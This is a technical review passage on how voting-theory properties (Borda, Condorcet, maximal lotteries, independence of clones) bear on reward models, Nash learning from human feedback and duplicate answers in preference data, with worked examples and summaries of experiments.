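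With three options and no equal margins, Ranked Pairs and Schulze always agree, since both overturn the narrowest win in any cycle. With four options they can disagree. Suppose Y beats Z by 11, W beats Y by 9, X beats Y by 7, X beats Z by 5, Z beats W by 3 and W beats X by 1. Ranked Pairs locks in the first four results and skips Z over W, because W is already ranked above Y and Y above Z. It then locks in W over X, so W wins. Under Schulze, X has a chain to W through Z with a strength of 3. W's best chain to X is its direct win, with a strength of 1, so X wins.

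**Maximal lotteries.** This method gives each option a probability. Let $M(y,y')$ be the majority margin of $y$ over $y'$. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution $p$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\;y'\sim q}\big[M(y,y')\big] \ge 0 \quad\text{for every distribution } q$$

In other words, if we draw one option from $p$ and another from any other distribution, the expected majority margin never favors the second option. Equivalently, $p$ is an optimal strategy in a two-player game where each player picks an option and the payoff is the majority margin. Such a strategy always exists, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, and it is unique except when there are special ties.

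For the eleven ballots, the expected margin against each colour must be exactly zero:

- Against red: $-3p_{\text{blue}} + p_{\text{green}} = 0$
- Against blue: $3p_{\text{red}} - 7p_{\text{green}} = 0$
- Against green: $-p_{\text{red}} + 7p_{\text{blue}} = 0$

The solution is a lottery that picks red with probability 7/11 (about 64%), blue with 1/11 (about 9%) and green with 3/11 (about 27%). Blue wins the Borda count but has the smallest probability in the lottery. Its big win over green helps it little because the lottery mostly picks red, which beats blue. Green is more likely than blue because it is the only colour that beats red.

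When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it. On the five ballots, it gives blue a probability of 1. It randomizes to resolve cycles, not to share the output among groups in proportion to their size. Xiao and colleagues argue that proportional sharing may be fairer. If three people prefer one answer and two prefer another, they would have the model give the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%.

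### Fitting a reward model to majority labels

When developers give each pair of answers a single majority label before fitting the reward model, the model's scores follow the Copeland order. Xiao and colleagues prove this assuming every annotator has a complete ranking of the answers, the data cover every pair, and training can set each answer's score freely.

The proof adds one step to the Borda theorem. After majority labelling, an answer wins either all or none of its comparisons with a given rival. Its average win rate, which the scores follow, is therefore the share of rivals it beats by majority. Ranking answers by this share is Copeland's rule, which is equivalent to the Borda count with every majority treated as unanimous.

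On the five ballots, the new labels put blue above both red and green, and red above green. Blue now wins every recorded comparison, as any Condorcet winner would, so its score would grow without limit if squared scores weren't penalized. The penalized scores keep the Copeland order but place red exactly halfway between blue and green, even though all five ballots rank red above green and blue beats red by only one vote.

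Throwing away the margins also makes the result sensitive to sampling. If 60% of a large population prefers blue to red, a developer needs about 65 randomly chosen annotators on that pair for the majority label to be correct 95% of the time. If the population splits 41 to 40, as between A and B in Condorcet's example, the developer needs nearly 18,000. Sampling errors near an even split can reverse a majority label but barely change a Borda score.

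Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF works well, despite behaving like Borda, because usually only one annotator labels each pair. Every preference share in the data is then 0% or 100%, so standard training already follows Copeland and finds the Condorcet winner if there is one. This holds even if an annotator's own choices form a cycle.

The weakness is that the "majority" on each pair is then one person. Suppose a developer draws one of the five participants at random, separately for each pair of colours. Red beats both rivals 40% of the time, and blue does so 36% of the time. In the other 24%, the labels form a cycle and the colours get equal scores. Red is the most frequent winner even though blue is the Condorcet winner of the whole group. Red also has the most wins on average, because an option's expected number of wins under this sampling is its Borda score divided by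 the number of participants. A reward model that pools such labels across many similar prompts would therefore rank options by Borda score again. The theorem shows that training agrees with the recorded labels, which is much weaker than agreeing with the majorities in the population. Xiao and colleagues describe the agreement with Condorcet as "largely incidental", a result of the cost of hiring more annotators. They recommend majority labels for developers who collect several judgments per pair.

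Majority labels are riskier when one formula has to score all the answers. Ge and colleagues show that for linear rewards, fitting to majority labels reproduces the majority ranking whenever the formula can express it. But they prove that no linear method using only majority preferences can always respect unanimous ones. A five-to-nothing vote produces the same label as a three-to-two vote, so when the formula can't satisfy every label, it may break a unanimous one. Their alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, considers only the rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. From these, it picks the ranking whose first answer has the highest Copeland score, then chooses the second answer the same way, and so on.

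### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, or NLHF, does without a single score per answer. It uses a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the chance that a person would prefer one to the other. Since the prediction concerns a pair, the model can represent a cycle. Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the chance that a person prefers an answer from language model $\pi$ to an answer from language model $\pi'$. Training looks for

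$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

which is the language model that does best against its toughest possible opponent. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of this game.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery. If nobody is indifferent, the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$ is one half plus half the margin, where the margin is a share of participants. Replacing margins with win probabilities therefore changes the payoffs but not the best strategy. The proof also covers indifferent annotators, as long as they choose at random. An indifferent annotator who tends to pick the first answer shown would break that condition, so the answers should appear in random order.

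In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as they do in RLHF. Halpern and colleagues note that the trained model then approaches the equilibrium of a modified game. That equilibrium equals the maximal lottery only if there is no penalty and training can adjust every answer's probability freely.

One way to find the equilibrium is self-play. In Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), the method that Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested, each round has three steps:

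1. The current language model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. Each answer receives a reward equal to its average chance of beating the others in the batch.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

The reward in step 2 is itself a Borda score, but unlike in ordinary RLHF, the rival answers come from the model as it changes. On the five ballots, if the three colours start equally common, red gains the most at first and green declines. Once green falls below a fifth of the answers, blue has the highest win rate and takes over. A reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons keeps rewarding red for beating green, even when the language model has nearly stopped producing green.

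In a cycle, self-play has no single answer to settle on. SPO therefore returns an even mixture of the models from all rounds.

### Tests on language models

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested these predictions on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model, without instruction tuning. The prompt asked for the model's favourite colour. For each test, they generated 2,048 comparisons by drawing two colours, then drawing a participant from a specified population and recording which colour that participant would choose. They trained one copy of Gemma on a reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and another with SPO. Neither run penalised the model for diverging from its starting version.

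| Population | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| The five ballots | Red, with probability close to 1 | Blue, with probability close to 1 |
| The same people, without green | Blue, with probability close to 1 | Blue, with probability close to 1 |
| Three people in an even cycle | One arbitrary colour (green in the reported run) | Each colour about a third of the time |

These results match the calculations. RLHF switched from blue to red when green became available, even though nobody had changed their mind about blue and red.

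The experiment is a narrow test of real training. It used one prompt with three possible answers, and the researchers chose populations on which the two methods must disagree. SPO's rewards came directly from the tallied share of choices for each pair of colours, so it didn't need a preference model that could make mistakes. A developer wouldn't have that advantage with open-ended answers. The researchers also filled 10% of every batch with colours drawn at random to help SPO keep exploring.

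Maura-Rivero and colleagues review two studies that ran more realistic tests, using a public dataset of summaries with human preference labels. In the 2023 paper that introduced NLHF, preference models agreed with human ratings more often than reward models did, and NLHF beat an RLHF baseline. In a 2024 comparison of several algorithms, a related method called Online IPO also beat RLHF. Both studies trained a T5X language model and used another Google model, PaLM 2, to judge the finished summaries.

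Those results favour learning from pairs, but they don't show that the voting rule made the difference. NLHF could have done better because a preference model predicts choices more accurately, or because self-play trains on newly generated answers. Attributing the improvement to the Condorcet property would require prompts on which the Borda and Condorcet winners are known to differ.

### The case for the Borda winner

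Scholars have disagreed since the eighteenth century about which of the two winners should be chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Donald Saari and Michael Dummett among those who defend the Borda winner, and Mathias Risse and Steven Brams among those who defend the Condorcet winner.

One argument for Borda is that it meets H. Peyton Young's consistency condition, which requires that if an option comes top in each of several groups, it also comes top when those groups vote together. According to Maskin, Young showed in 1975 that a rule that treats all participants alike and all options alike can meet this condition only if it is a scoring rule.

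The colour example shows how Condorcet methods can fail when groups are merged. Suppose a second group of six participants joins the original five, with two each for the rankings blue, green, red; green, red, blue; and red, blue, green. The three colours are symmetric in the second group, so they tie for first place. Blue comes top in both groups, alone in the first and tied in the second. But among all eleven participants, red beats blue by 6 to 5 and green by 7 to 4. Red is now the Condorcet winner, so every Condorcet method must choose red instead of blue.

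The reversal doesn't depend on the tie. If we double both groups and add to the second one participant who ranks blue, green, red, blue wins each group outright under both Ranked Pairs and Schulze. Yet red wins when the groups are merged, beating blue 12 to 11 and green 14 to 9. A developer who pools annotations from several countries could face the same reversal. However, plurality also satisfies Young's condition, so the condition doesn't single out Borda.

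Maskin's defence does single out Borda. It starts from Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a group's order of two options should depend only on how each participant orders those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can satisfy this condition for all possible ballots while also producing a consistent ranking, respecting unanimous preferences and avoiding a dictator. Borda violates independence. If the two participants who rank red, green, blue moved green to last place, blue would win by 8 points to 7, even though nobody had changed their order of red and blue.

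Maskin argues that such a change should matter because green's position is evidence of how strongly a participant prefers red or blue. A participant who places green between red and blue probably sees a wider gap between them than one who places green below both. He proves this for an observer who can't tell in advance which option is likely to be better. For example, if each participant's three utilities are drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the expected gap between red and blue is 0.5 when green lies between them and 0.25 when it doesn't. On the five ballots, the two participants who prefer red have an expected combined gap of 1, and the three who prefer blue have 0.75, so red comes out ahead, as it does under Borda.

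He therefore weakens Arrow's condition to let the group's order of two options also depend on how many options each participant ranks between them, but on nothing else about the ballots. Borda is the only rule that satisfies this condition and a few others that nearly all standard rules meet, such as treating participants equally. One of the others, a weak form of Young's condition, requires that if several groups arrive at exactly the same strict ranking, its top option also wins when the groups merge. Copeland satisfies this weak form.

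Maskin's theorem assumed a continuum of participants. Barokas and Nitzan (2025) extended it to finite groups in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* by also requiring that small changes in preferences not have outsized effects. The condition about merging is necessary, since Maskin reports a rule for three options, devised by Gabriel Gendler, that satisfies all the other conditions but isn't Borda.

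The argument is weakest where it assumes an observer who can't tell the options apart, since a developer knows where the answers came from. If green is a light rewording of red, its place between red and blue is almost no evidence of how much anyone minds getting blue. The argument is therefore stronger for a list of distinct principles than for a batch of answers sampled from one model.

Borda also responds to breadth of support. Halpern and colleagues describe its winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. Red fits that description because nobody ranks it last. They also note the standard objection that bland answers can beat distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Breadth doesn't explain every Borda win. In Condorcet's 81 ballots, A and B have eleven last places each, and B wins because more people rank it first.

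### The case for the Condorcet winner

The oldest argument for Condorcet methods is stability. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) notes that a coordinated majority can overthrow any candidate except the Condorcet winner. If red won on the five ballots, three participants could propose replacing it with blue and win the vote. Annotators can't call such a vote on a trained model, so stability matters less here than in a legislature. But if users saw the red and blue answers side by side, most would still say the model had given the wrong one.

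Condorcet methods also depend less on losing options. Removing a losing option never stops a Condorcet winner from winning, and adding an option can do so only if the new option beats or ties the winner head to head. On the five ballots, blue wins with or without green. This matters in training, where the losing answers are whatever the language model happened to write. It also matters for near-duplicates, which the next two sections cover.

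This protection disappears in a cycle. With the eleven ballots that produced a cycle, the maximal lottery picks red 64% of the time and green 27% of the time. Removing green raises red's probability to 100%, while removing blue instead raises green's to 100%. Maximal lotteries satisfy a version of Arrow's independence that applies to participants' preferences over lotteries, but it doesn't keep an option's probability fixed when a rival is removed.

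*Balancing Democracy*, by Nitzan and Nitzan, tries to settle the dispute by measuring what is lost under each rule when the two rules order a pair of options differently. The loss under majority rule is the Borda-preferred option's lead in points, divided by that option's total. The loss under Borda is the majority's lead in votes, divided by the size of the majority. On the five ballots, the loss is (7 − 6)/7, or 14%, under majority rule and (3 − 2)/3, or 33%, under Borda. For A and B in Condorcet's 81 ballots, the loss is larger under majority rule (8/109, or about 7%) than under Borda (1/41, or about 2%). Nitzan and Nitzan find that the average loss over possible sets of ballots is smaller under majority rule.

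Their measure is too sensitive to the point scale to settle the question. Adding one point to every place, so that last place earns one instead of none, would leave the Borda order unchanged but reduce the measured loss from majority rule on the five ballots from 1/7 to 1/12. The same approach also ranks plurality above majority rule, although Borda and Condorcet both developed their methods because they thought plurality was unacceptable.

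## How do duplicate options change a Borda-like result?

Adding green, a clone of red, to the five ballots turns a win for blue into a Borda win for red. Maura-Rivero and colleagues present this reversal as a failure of Arrow's independence condition, which applies to any third option. The reversal also violates a weaker condition that applies only to clones.

### Tideman's criterion

Tideman proposed independence of clones in 1987 as a test for voting rules. Procaccia and colleagues state it for a rule that picks one winner from full rankings. Take any set of clones and remove one of them. The rule passes if two things always hold:

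- An option outside the set wins after the removal exactly when it won before.
- Some member of the set wins after the removal exactly when some member won before.

Borda fails the criterion on the five ballots. Blue is outside the set of red and green, and it beats either one by three votes to two when the other is removed, so it should also win when both are present. The criterion does allow the winner to change within the set. If someone adds a better version of a winning answer, the better version may win instead.

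Later research on the criterion included work from 2010 on manipulating elections by cloning candidates. In 2024 Conitzer and colleagues recommended the criterion for RLHF because a chatbot's answers to one prompt can be very similar.

Procaccia and colleagues adapt it to reward models in two ways. They require that adding a clone leave every score unchanged, since a reward model's scores matter even for answers that don't come first. They also define a clone more narrowly, as an answer with the same features as an existing one, so every participant values the two equally. Green isn't a clone of red in that sense, because all five participants prefer red. The choice of definition greatly affects how copies change a Borda-like total.

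### How many inferior copies it takes

Suppose the options are blue, red and $k$ clones of red, which everyone ranks directly below red. A share $p$ of participants ranks blue first, then red, then the clones, and the rest rank red first, then the clones, then blue.

Blue beats each of its $k+1$ rivals on a share $p$ of the ballots, so its average win rate is $p$ however many clones there are. Red beats blue on a share $1-p$ of the ballots and beats every clone on all of them, which gives it an average win rate of

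$$\frac{(1-p)+k}{k+1} = 1-\frac{p}{k+1}$$

Red therefore overtakes blue when

$$k+1 > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With a 60% majority for blue, as on the five ballots, one clone is enough. If 90% prefer blue, it takes nine:

| Clones below red | Blue's average win rate | Red's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 90% | 55% |
| 4 | 90% | 82% |
| 8 | 90% | 90% |
| 9 | 90% | 91% |

The clones change the result only by adding options that red easily beats, which raises red's score without lowering blue's. A single clone raises red's score from 10% to 55%.

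In training, the result depends on how often the developer samples the inferior versions. If the developer samples blue and red equally often, red overtakes blue despite a 90% majority for blue only when versions ranked below red make up more than 80% of all sampled answers. For the 60% majority on the five ballots, the threshold was 20%.

### Copies that nobody can tell apart

Real near-duplicates are rarely worse in everyone's eyes. Suppose instead that a share $q$ of participants prefers red to any given clone, while each participant still puts the whole set on the same side of blue. Red's average win rate becomes $(1-p+kq)/(k+1)$, and red overtakes blue when

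$$k\,(q-p) > 2p-1$$

If blue has a majority, red can meet this condition only if $q$ is larger than $p$, meaning that more participants prefer red to its clones than prefer blue to red. With a 60% majority for blue, red needs one clone to win if everyone prefers red to its clones, two if 80% do, and three if 70% do. If 60% or fewer do, no number of clones is enough.

When nobody can tell the copies apart, each beats any other half the time, so $q$ is 50% and the majority's option keeps its lead. The copies pull red's win rate up towards 50%, which can shrink blue's lead in win rate by up to half. The fitted scores don't change if the developer uses no penalty on their size, because the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these pairwise shares exactly by giving every copy of red the same score and placing blue $\log(p/(1-p))$ above them. For a 60% majority, that gap is about 0.41 regardless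 of the number of copies.

This might suggest that harmless paraphrases are harmless in training too. They are, as long as the prompt has only two substantively different answers.

### Copying a third option

Procaccia and colleagues give a counterexample with three options and exact copies. Their population has three types of participant:

- 40% rank the options a, b, c.
- 30% rank them c, a, b.
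- 30% rank them b, c, a.

The participants choose with some noise, picking an option over the one just below it about 91% of the time and over the one two places below it about 99% of the time. The table shows how often each option beats each of the others, and its Borda score before and after adding a copy of c. An option's score is the sum of its win shares, counting its contest with itself as half a win.

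| Option | Against a | Against b | Against c | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 64% | 45% | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 36% | 50% | 64% | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 55% | 36% | 50% | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Adding a copy of option c changes the winner from a to b. The copy adds a second contest against c to every option's total. Option b gets 64% in that contest and a gets only 45%, so b gains 0.19 on a, which is more than the 0.09 by which it trailed. Option c resembles neither a nor b, and it stays last after the copy is added.

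The effect doesn't depend on the majority cycle in this example (a over b, b over c, c over a). If a beat c with 55% instead of losing with 45%, a would be the Condorcet winner and would start 0.19 ahead of b. Because b beats c more reliably than a does, each copy of c would then add 0.64 to b's score but only 0.55 to a's, and b would overtake a at the third copy.

Fitted scores follow average win rates, so the example proves that standard reward-model training fails the reward-model version of the criterion, even for exact copies. A developer can easily handle exact copies by merging their data before training, but near-duplicates are harder. For these, Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble many others, which the next section examines.

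### The "Describe Paris" experiment

To test whether this happens with text and a neural network, they used one question, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote short answers that focused on romance, art or food. The same model then served as the annotators. For each comparison, it received a description of a visitor's tastes and two answers, and returned the number of the preferred answer.

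| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

These are the three types from the counterexample, with romance as a, art as b and food as c. The researchers collected two sets of 1,000 comparisons, and the annotators' tastes were the same for both. In one set, they drew each answer's topic at random from the three. In the other, they added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, so about half of the answers were about eating.

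A small network then learned to score the answers from their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Over 20 training runs, romance's average score was the highest when the network was trained on the first set, and art's was the highest when it was trained on the second, as the counterexample predicts.

Because gpt-4o-mini wrote new answers for each comparison, the network could only have learned a ranking of topics by treating similar texts alike. The flip therefore suggests that an imbalance between kinds of answer can have a similar effect to an imbalance between individual options.

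The study is only weak evidence about ordinary training. The researchers chose the one population for which they already knew a copy would change the winner. They also told the model which topic to write about, and they acknowledge that answers to a plain request to describe Paris may be more balanced and fall less neatly into categories. "Restaurants" is a much looser duplicate of "food" than a paraphrase would be. They didn't train a chatbot on the scores, and they say the study doesn't show how common clones are in practice.

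### Choosing one answer from a longer list

Under plurality, copies can hurt each other by splitting first-place votes. Green takes none from red on the five ballots because nobody ranks green first. But if 60% of participants want a red answer and split evenly between two shades of it, each shade gets 30% of the first places and blue wins with 40%. The Borda count would keep both shades ahead of blue.

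Vote splitting can affect training when annotators pick their favourite from three or more answers. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with guesses at someone's favourite pet. Half the population prefers dogs and half prefers cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get half the votes when they are the only answers. If "feline" is added, dog lovers should still choose "dog", which should keep its half while "cat" and "feline" get a quarter each.

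The usual way to extend the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists makes the chance of choosing an answer proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the answer's score. The ratio between two answers' chances then can't depend on what else is on the list. This property is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but unlike Arrow's condition of the same name, it applies to individual choices. If "cat", a synonym for "cat" and "dog" have equal scores, the formula gives each a one-third chance, so adding the synonym lowers the chance of choosing "dog" from a half to a third.

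The error reverses when a developer fits scores to real choices. Suppose 60% of annotators like one kind of answer, 40% like another, and each list has two answers of the first kind and one of the second. The annotators' choices split 30%, 30% and 40%. The model must score the minority's answer about 0.29 above the other two to reproduce those shares. If the same model were fitted to pairs with one answer of each kind, it would score the minority's answer 0.41 below the majority's.

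Xu and colleagues prove a general version for two kinds of answer, where participants are indifferent between answers of the same kind. Let the starting model write an answer of the majority's kind with probability $\zeta$, and let each list contain $n$ answers. With enough data and three or more answers per list, training settles on the minority's kind whenever the majority's share of participants is smaller than

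$$F(\zeta)=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^{n}}{1-\zeta^{n}-(1-\zeta)^{n}}$$

To win, a majority must be larger than the average share of its preferred kind of answer on lists that contain both kinds. For pairs, that share is always one half, so any majority wins. If the starting model writes the majority's preferred kind 80% of the time, the share on lists of four is about 66%. A 60% majority then loses because the model so often writes the kind of answer that majority prefers.

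Another experiment used real text, with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tends to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, instructed to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. One training set had 800 pairs of answers, one from each model, and the other had 800 lists of four, with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. In both sets, the simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time.

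On new pairs, the reward model trained on pairs predicted the annotator's choice about 70% of the time, while the one trained on lists of four did so less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. GPT-3.5 accounted for a quarter of the answers and 30% of the choices, so fitting the model to those choices gave its answers above-average scores. As in the Paris study, the researchers used one prompt, simulated annotators and a deliberately lopsided mix of answers, although they report similar results for other prompts.

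They suggest converting each choice from a list into several pairwise ones, but warn that this may have its own flaws. If a developer recorded only that the chosen answer beat the other three, the Oppenheimer lists would still favour GPT-3.5. Its answer would gain three wins over GPT-4's answers each time it was chosen, but only one loss to them each time it wasn't, because the other two recorded wins would be between GPT-4's own answers. With a 30–70 split, GPT-3.5 would average 0.9 wins and 0.7 losses per list. Asking annotators for a full ranking and using every pair avoids this, provided each annotator ranks all the answers of the preferred kind first.

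Xu and colleagues consider the flaw "not pronounced" in standard training on pairs. The counterexample from Procaccia and colleagues seems to conflict with this because it rests on different assumptions. Copies can't overturn a majority in pairwise data when there are only two kinds of answer and people are indifferent between answers of the same kind. A third kind of answer, or a shared preference among the copies, makes such a reversal possible.

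Duplicates can also distort the results of some other methods, even with pairwise comparisons. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the spread of preferences in a population, scores an answer by the log-probability that the language model gives it. Xu and colleagues consider a case where one kind of answer has 60% support and ten equivalent wordings. If the other kind also has ten wordings, the trained model produces the majority's kind 60% of the time. If the other kind has a hundred, this falls to 13%, because the method fixes the ratio between the probabilities of individual wordings, so extra wordings raise a kind's total share. They expect the method to favour long answers, which have many more equivalent wordings than short ones.

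### Why sampled answers are so alike

Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model often concentrates its probability on a few ideas and styles, so one substantive answer appears as many paraphrases, in different orders and at different lengths. How many versions annotators see depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the answers, and may have little to do with what people want.

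Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used 100 open-ended requests to measure how similar language models' answers are to one another. They drew 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models and compared the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Drawing answers from several models only partly avoids near-duplicates, since average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same self-help motto word for word.

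Two answers can be highly similar without sharing an idea. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas for the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after accounting for the shared topic.

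Their count of ideas is more useful here than the similarity scores. They asked each of 15 models 50 times for a metaphor about time, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river, so there is about a 72% chance that two picked at random would both use a river. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this is close to a worst case. Under the formula for inferior clones, a pool this lopsided has enough versions of one idea to overturn even a 90% majority, but only if participants also agree almost unanimously on which river metaphor is best.

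Zhang and colleagues found that candidate answers in preference data were too alike for many training methods to learn how people's preferences differ, even when the answers came from several models. They therefore sampled answers so that including one made similar ones less likely to be included.

Two audits of public datasets measure how similar the two answers in a comparison are. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared the winning and losing answers in four datasets. Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness had many more similar pairs than the others. A dataset from the chatbot comparison project LMSYS also had more similar pairs than dissimilar ones, even though it draws on a much wider range of models. The clone calculations use the number of versions of an answer across a dataset, which similarity within pairs doesn't measure. A dataset could consist entirely of pairs of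 near-identical answers and still cover many ideas evenly.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked the recorded choices against a separate set of reward scores. In four datasets, the chosen answer had the higher score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the paper suggests near-identical answers as one possible reason. If annotators choose between such answers roughly at random, the answers behave like the indistinguishable copies above. But in a dataset of computer code, the paper also found pairs in which both programs work identically and the chosen one only adds comments. If the commented version wins every time, the uncommented one is an inferior clone that supplies easy wins, like green on the five ballots.

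## Which methods withstand near-duplicates?

A training method withstands near-duplicates if adding one barely changes the scores it learns. To make this precise, Procaccia and colleagues treat each answer as a point in space, such as its embedding, so that similar answers lie close together. They call a method robust to approximate clones if it meets a condition for every set of answers and every tolerance $\delta > 0$. There must be a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, whenever a new answer $x'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of an existing answer $x$:

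- the scores of $x$ and $x'$ differ by at most $\delta$;
- no existing answer's score changes by more than $\delta$.

The definition assumes that the recorded comparisons match the population's preferences both before and after the copy is added. If there are too few comparisons for that, those involving the copy add new evidence about what people like, so the scores should change.

The distance $\varepsilon$ may depend on which answers are already in the set. Halpern and colleagues restate the definition with a single $\varepsilon$ for all sets of answers, which is stronger than what Procaccia and colleagues prove for their own method. Standard reward-model training fails both versions because it fails even for exact copies.

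### Weighting answers by the space around them

Procaccia and colleagues propose a weighted version of the usual fit. The developer first chooses a space $S$ of possible answers. The weight $w(y)$ of a sampled answer $y$ is the share of $S$ that lies closer to $y$ than to any other sampled answer. Training then minimizes

$$-\sum_{y,y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y\succ y')\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

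where the last term is the penalty that keeps scores finite. An answer in a crowded region has little space to itself, so its comparisons count for less.

In their illustration, the answer space is a square with sides of length 1, with answers at three of its corners. They then add a near-copy of the answer at (1, 1).

| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
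| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the copy | – | 0.395 |

The copy takes most of the original's weight because it lies between the original and the rest of the square. Their combined weight is 0.42, up from 0.375 for the original alone. A closer copy, at (0.99, 1), would raise the total only to 0.38. If all answers counted equally, that corner's share would have risen from a third to a half.

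The fitted scores rank answers by their weighted average win rate, $\sum_{y'} w(y')P(y\succ y')$. This is the Borda theorem with the weights in place of the sampling frequencies $D$, so the ranking is still Borda-like, but how much each rival counts no longer depends on how often the language model produces it. Procaccia and colleagues also interpret the method as an approximation to training on every answer in $S$, with the nearest sampled answer standing in for each missing one. If the sampled answers are spread evenly, all the weights are equal and the result matches standard training.

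In the counterexample with options a, b and c, copying c lifts b above a once c and its copies hold more than about 42.5% of the total weight. If a, b and c lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and a copy of c at (0.9, 1) has the same win shares as c, equal weighting raises the combined weight of c and its copy to 50%, from 33% for c alone, and b wins. With the new weights, the total rises from 37.5% to 42.0%, and a stays narrowly ahead.

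### What the guarantee assumes

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust if every annotator's preferences are smooth. Formally, there must be a constant $K$ such that annotator $i$'s rewards for any two answers satisfy

$$|r_i(x)-r_i(x')|\le K\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The proof compares the loss before and after adding the copy. If the copy had exactly the original's win shares and took weight only from the original, no score would change. A real near-copy also takes a little weight from other answers, and its win shares differ slightly from the original's. Both effects change the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The penalty on squared scores gives the loss enough curvature that the scores move by at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Making this bound ten times smaller therefore requires a copy a hundred times closer to the original.

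Smoothness can fail for text, because inserting "not" may reverse the meaning of an answer while leaving its embedding nearly unchanged. The assumption also excludes near-copies that are clearly worse than the original. In this model, annotators choose with Bradley–Terry noise, so two answers with nearly equal rewards for everyone must each win about half the time against the other, which rules out green on the five ballots.

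Weighting wouldn't make blue win there anyway. Suppose blue has half the weight while red and green share the other half equally. Green then has a quarter of the total, more than the fifth that red needs to overtake blue. But weighting does limit the damage from adding many inferior copies. If a share $p$ of participants prefers blue, red overtakes it only when the copies ranked below red hold more than $2p-1$ of the weight. Red's whole group has only half the weight, so no number of copies can overturn a majority of 75% or more. In the unweighted calculation, nine copies could overturn a 90% majority.

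The "Describe Paris" experiment tested the weighted fit with a neural network. The weighted fit gave romance, art and food about the same average scores whether or not "restaurants" was included as a topic, while the standard fit put art above romance once it was added. This is encouraging because each text appeared in only one comparison, far fewer than the theorem assumes. But the population was chosen to make standard training fail, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary data.

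### The choice of answer space

For the Paris test, Procaccia and colleagues used a unit cube in the embedding space as $S$, and report similar results for other choices. Most points in a high-dimensional cube don't correspond to any text that anyone would write, but they still affect the weights. An odd answer far from all the others can also receive a large weight because of the empty space around it.

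Halpern and colleagues object that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen embedding, distance and answer space. The developer no longer has to find duplicates but must still decide which answers count as close.

This choice can change the winner. With a, b and c at the same three corners and no copy, doubling the width of the answer space by extending it to the right changes their weights from 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375 to about 0.19, 0.375 and 0.44. Option c now has more than 42.5% of the weight, so b overtakes a, although nobody has changed their preferences or added an answer.

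*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) sets out general conditions for other weighting schemes, including that weights change continuously and that similar items share weight. It also gives a method for constructing such weights in Euclidean space. It suggests using them for benchmarks with overlapping tasks and for questionnaires that match voters to political parties. These schemes also need someone to choose a measure of distance.

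### Merging copies before training

Merging similar answers first is simpler and works for exact copies. But Procaccia and colleagues point out that no such preprocessing makes standard training robust to near-copies, because the definition of robustness must hold for every tolerance, however small.

Suppose the developer merges answers that lie within some fixed distance of each other, and $x$ and $z$ fall in the same group. The group's win shares are an average of theirs. Adding a copy of $x$ moves that average towards $x$, no matter how close the copy is. If the groups are tight, the shift is small and may not matter in practice. The cut-off is a less predictable problem, because an answer just outside it still counts as a full extra rival.

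Grouping also helps when each answer appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest clustering answers by their shared features and treating each cluster as an option, so that each option would appear in more comparisons. Some clusters might still resemble each other, so a developer could also weight the clusters.

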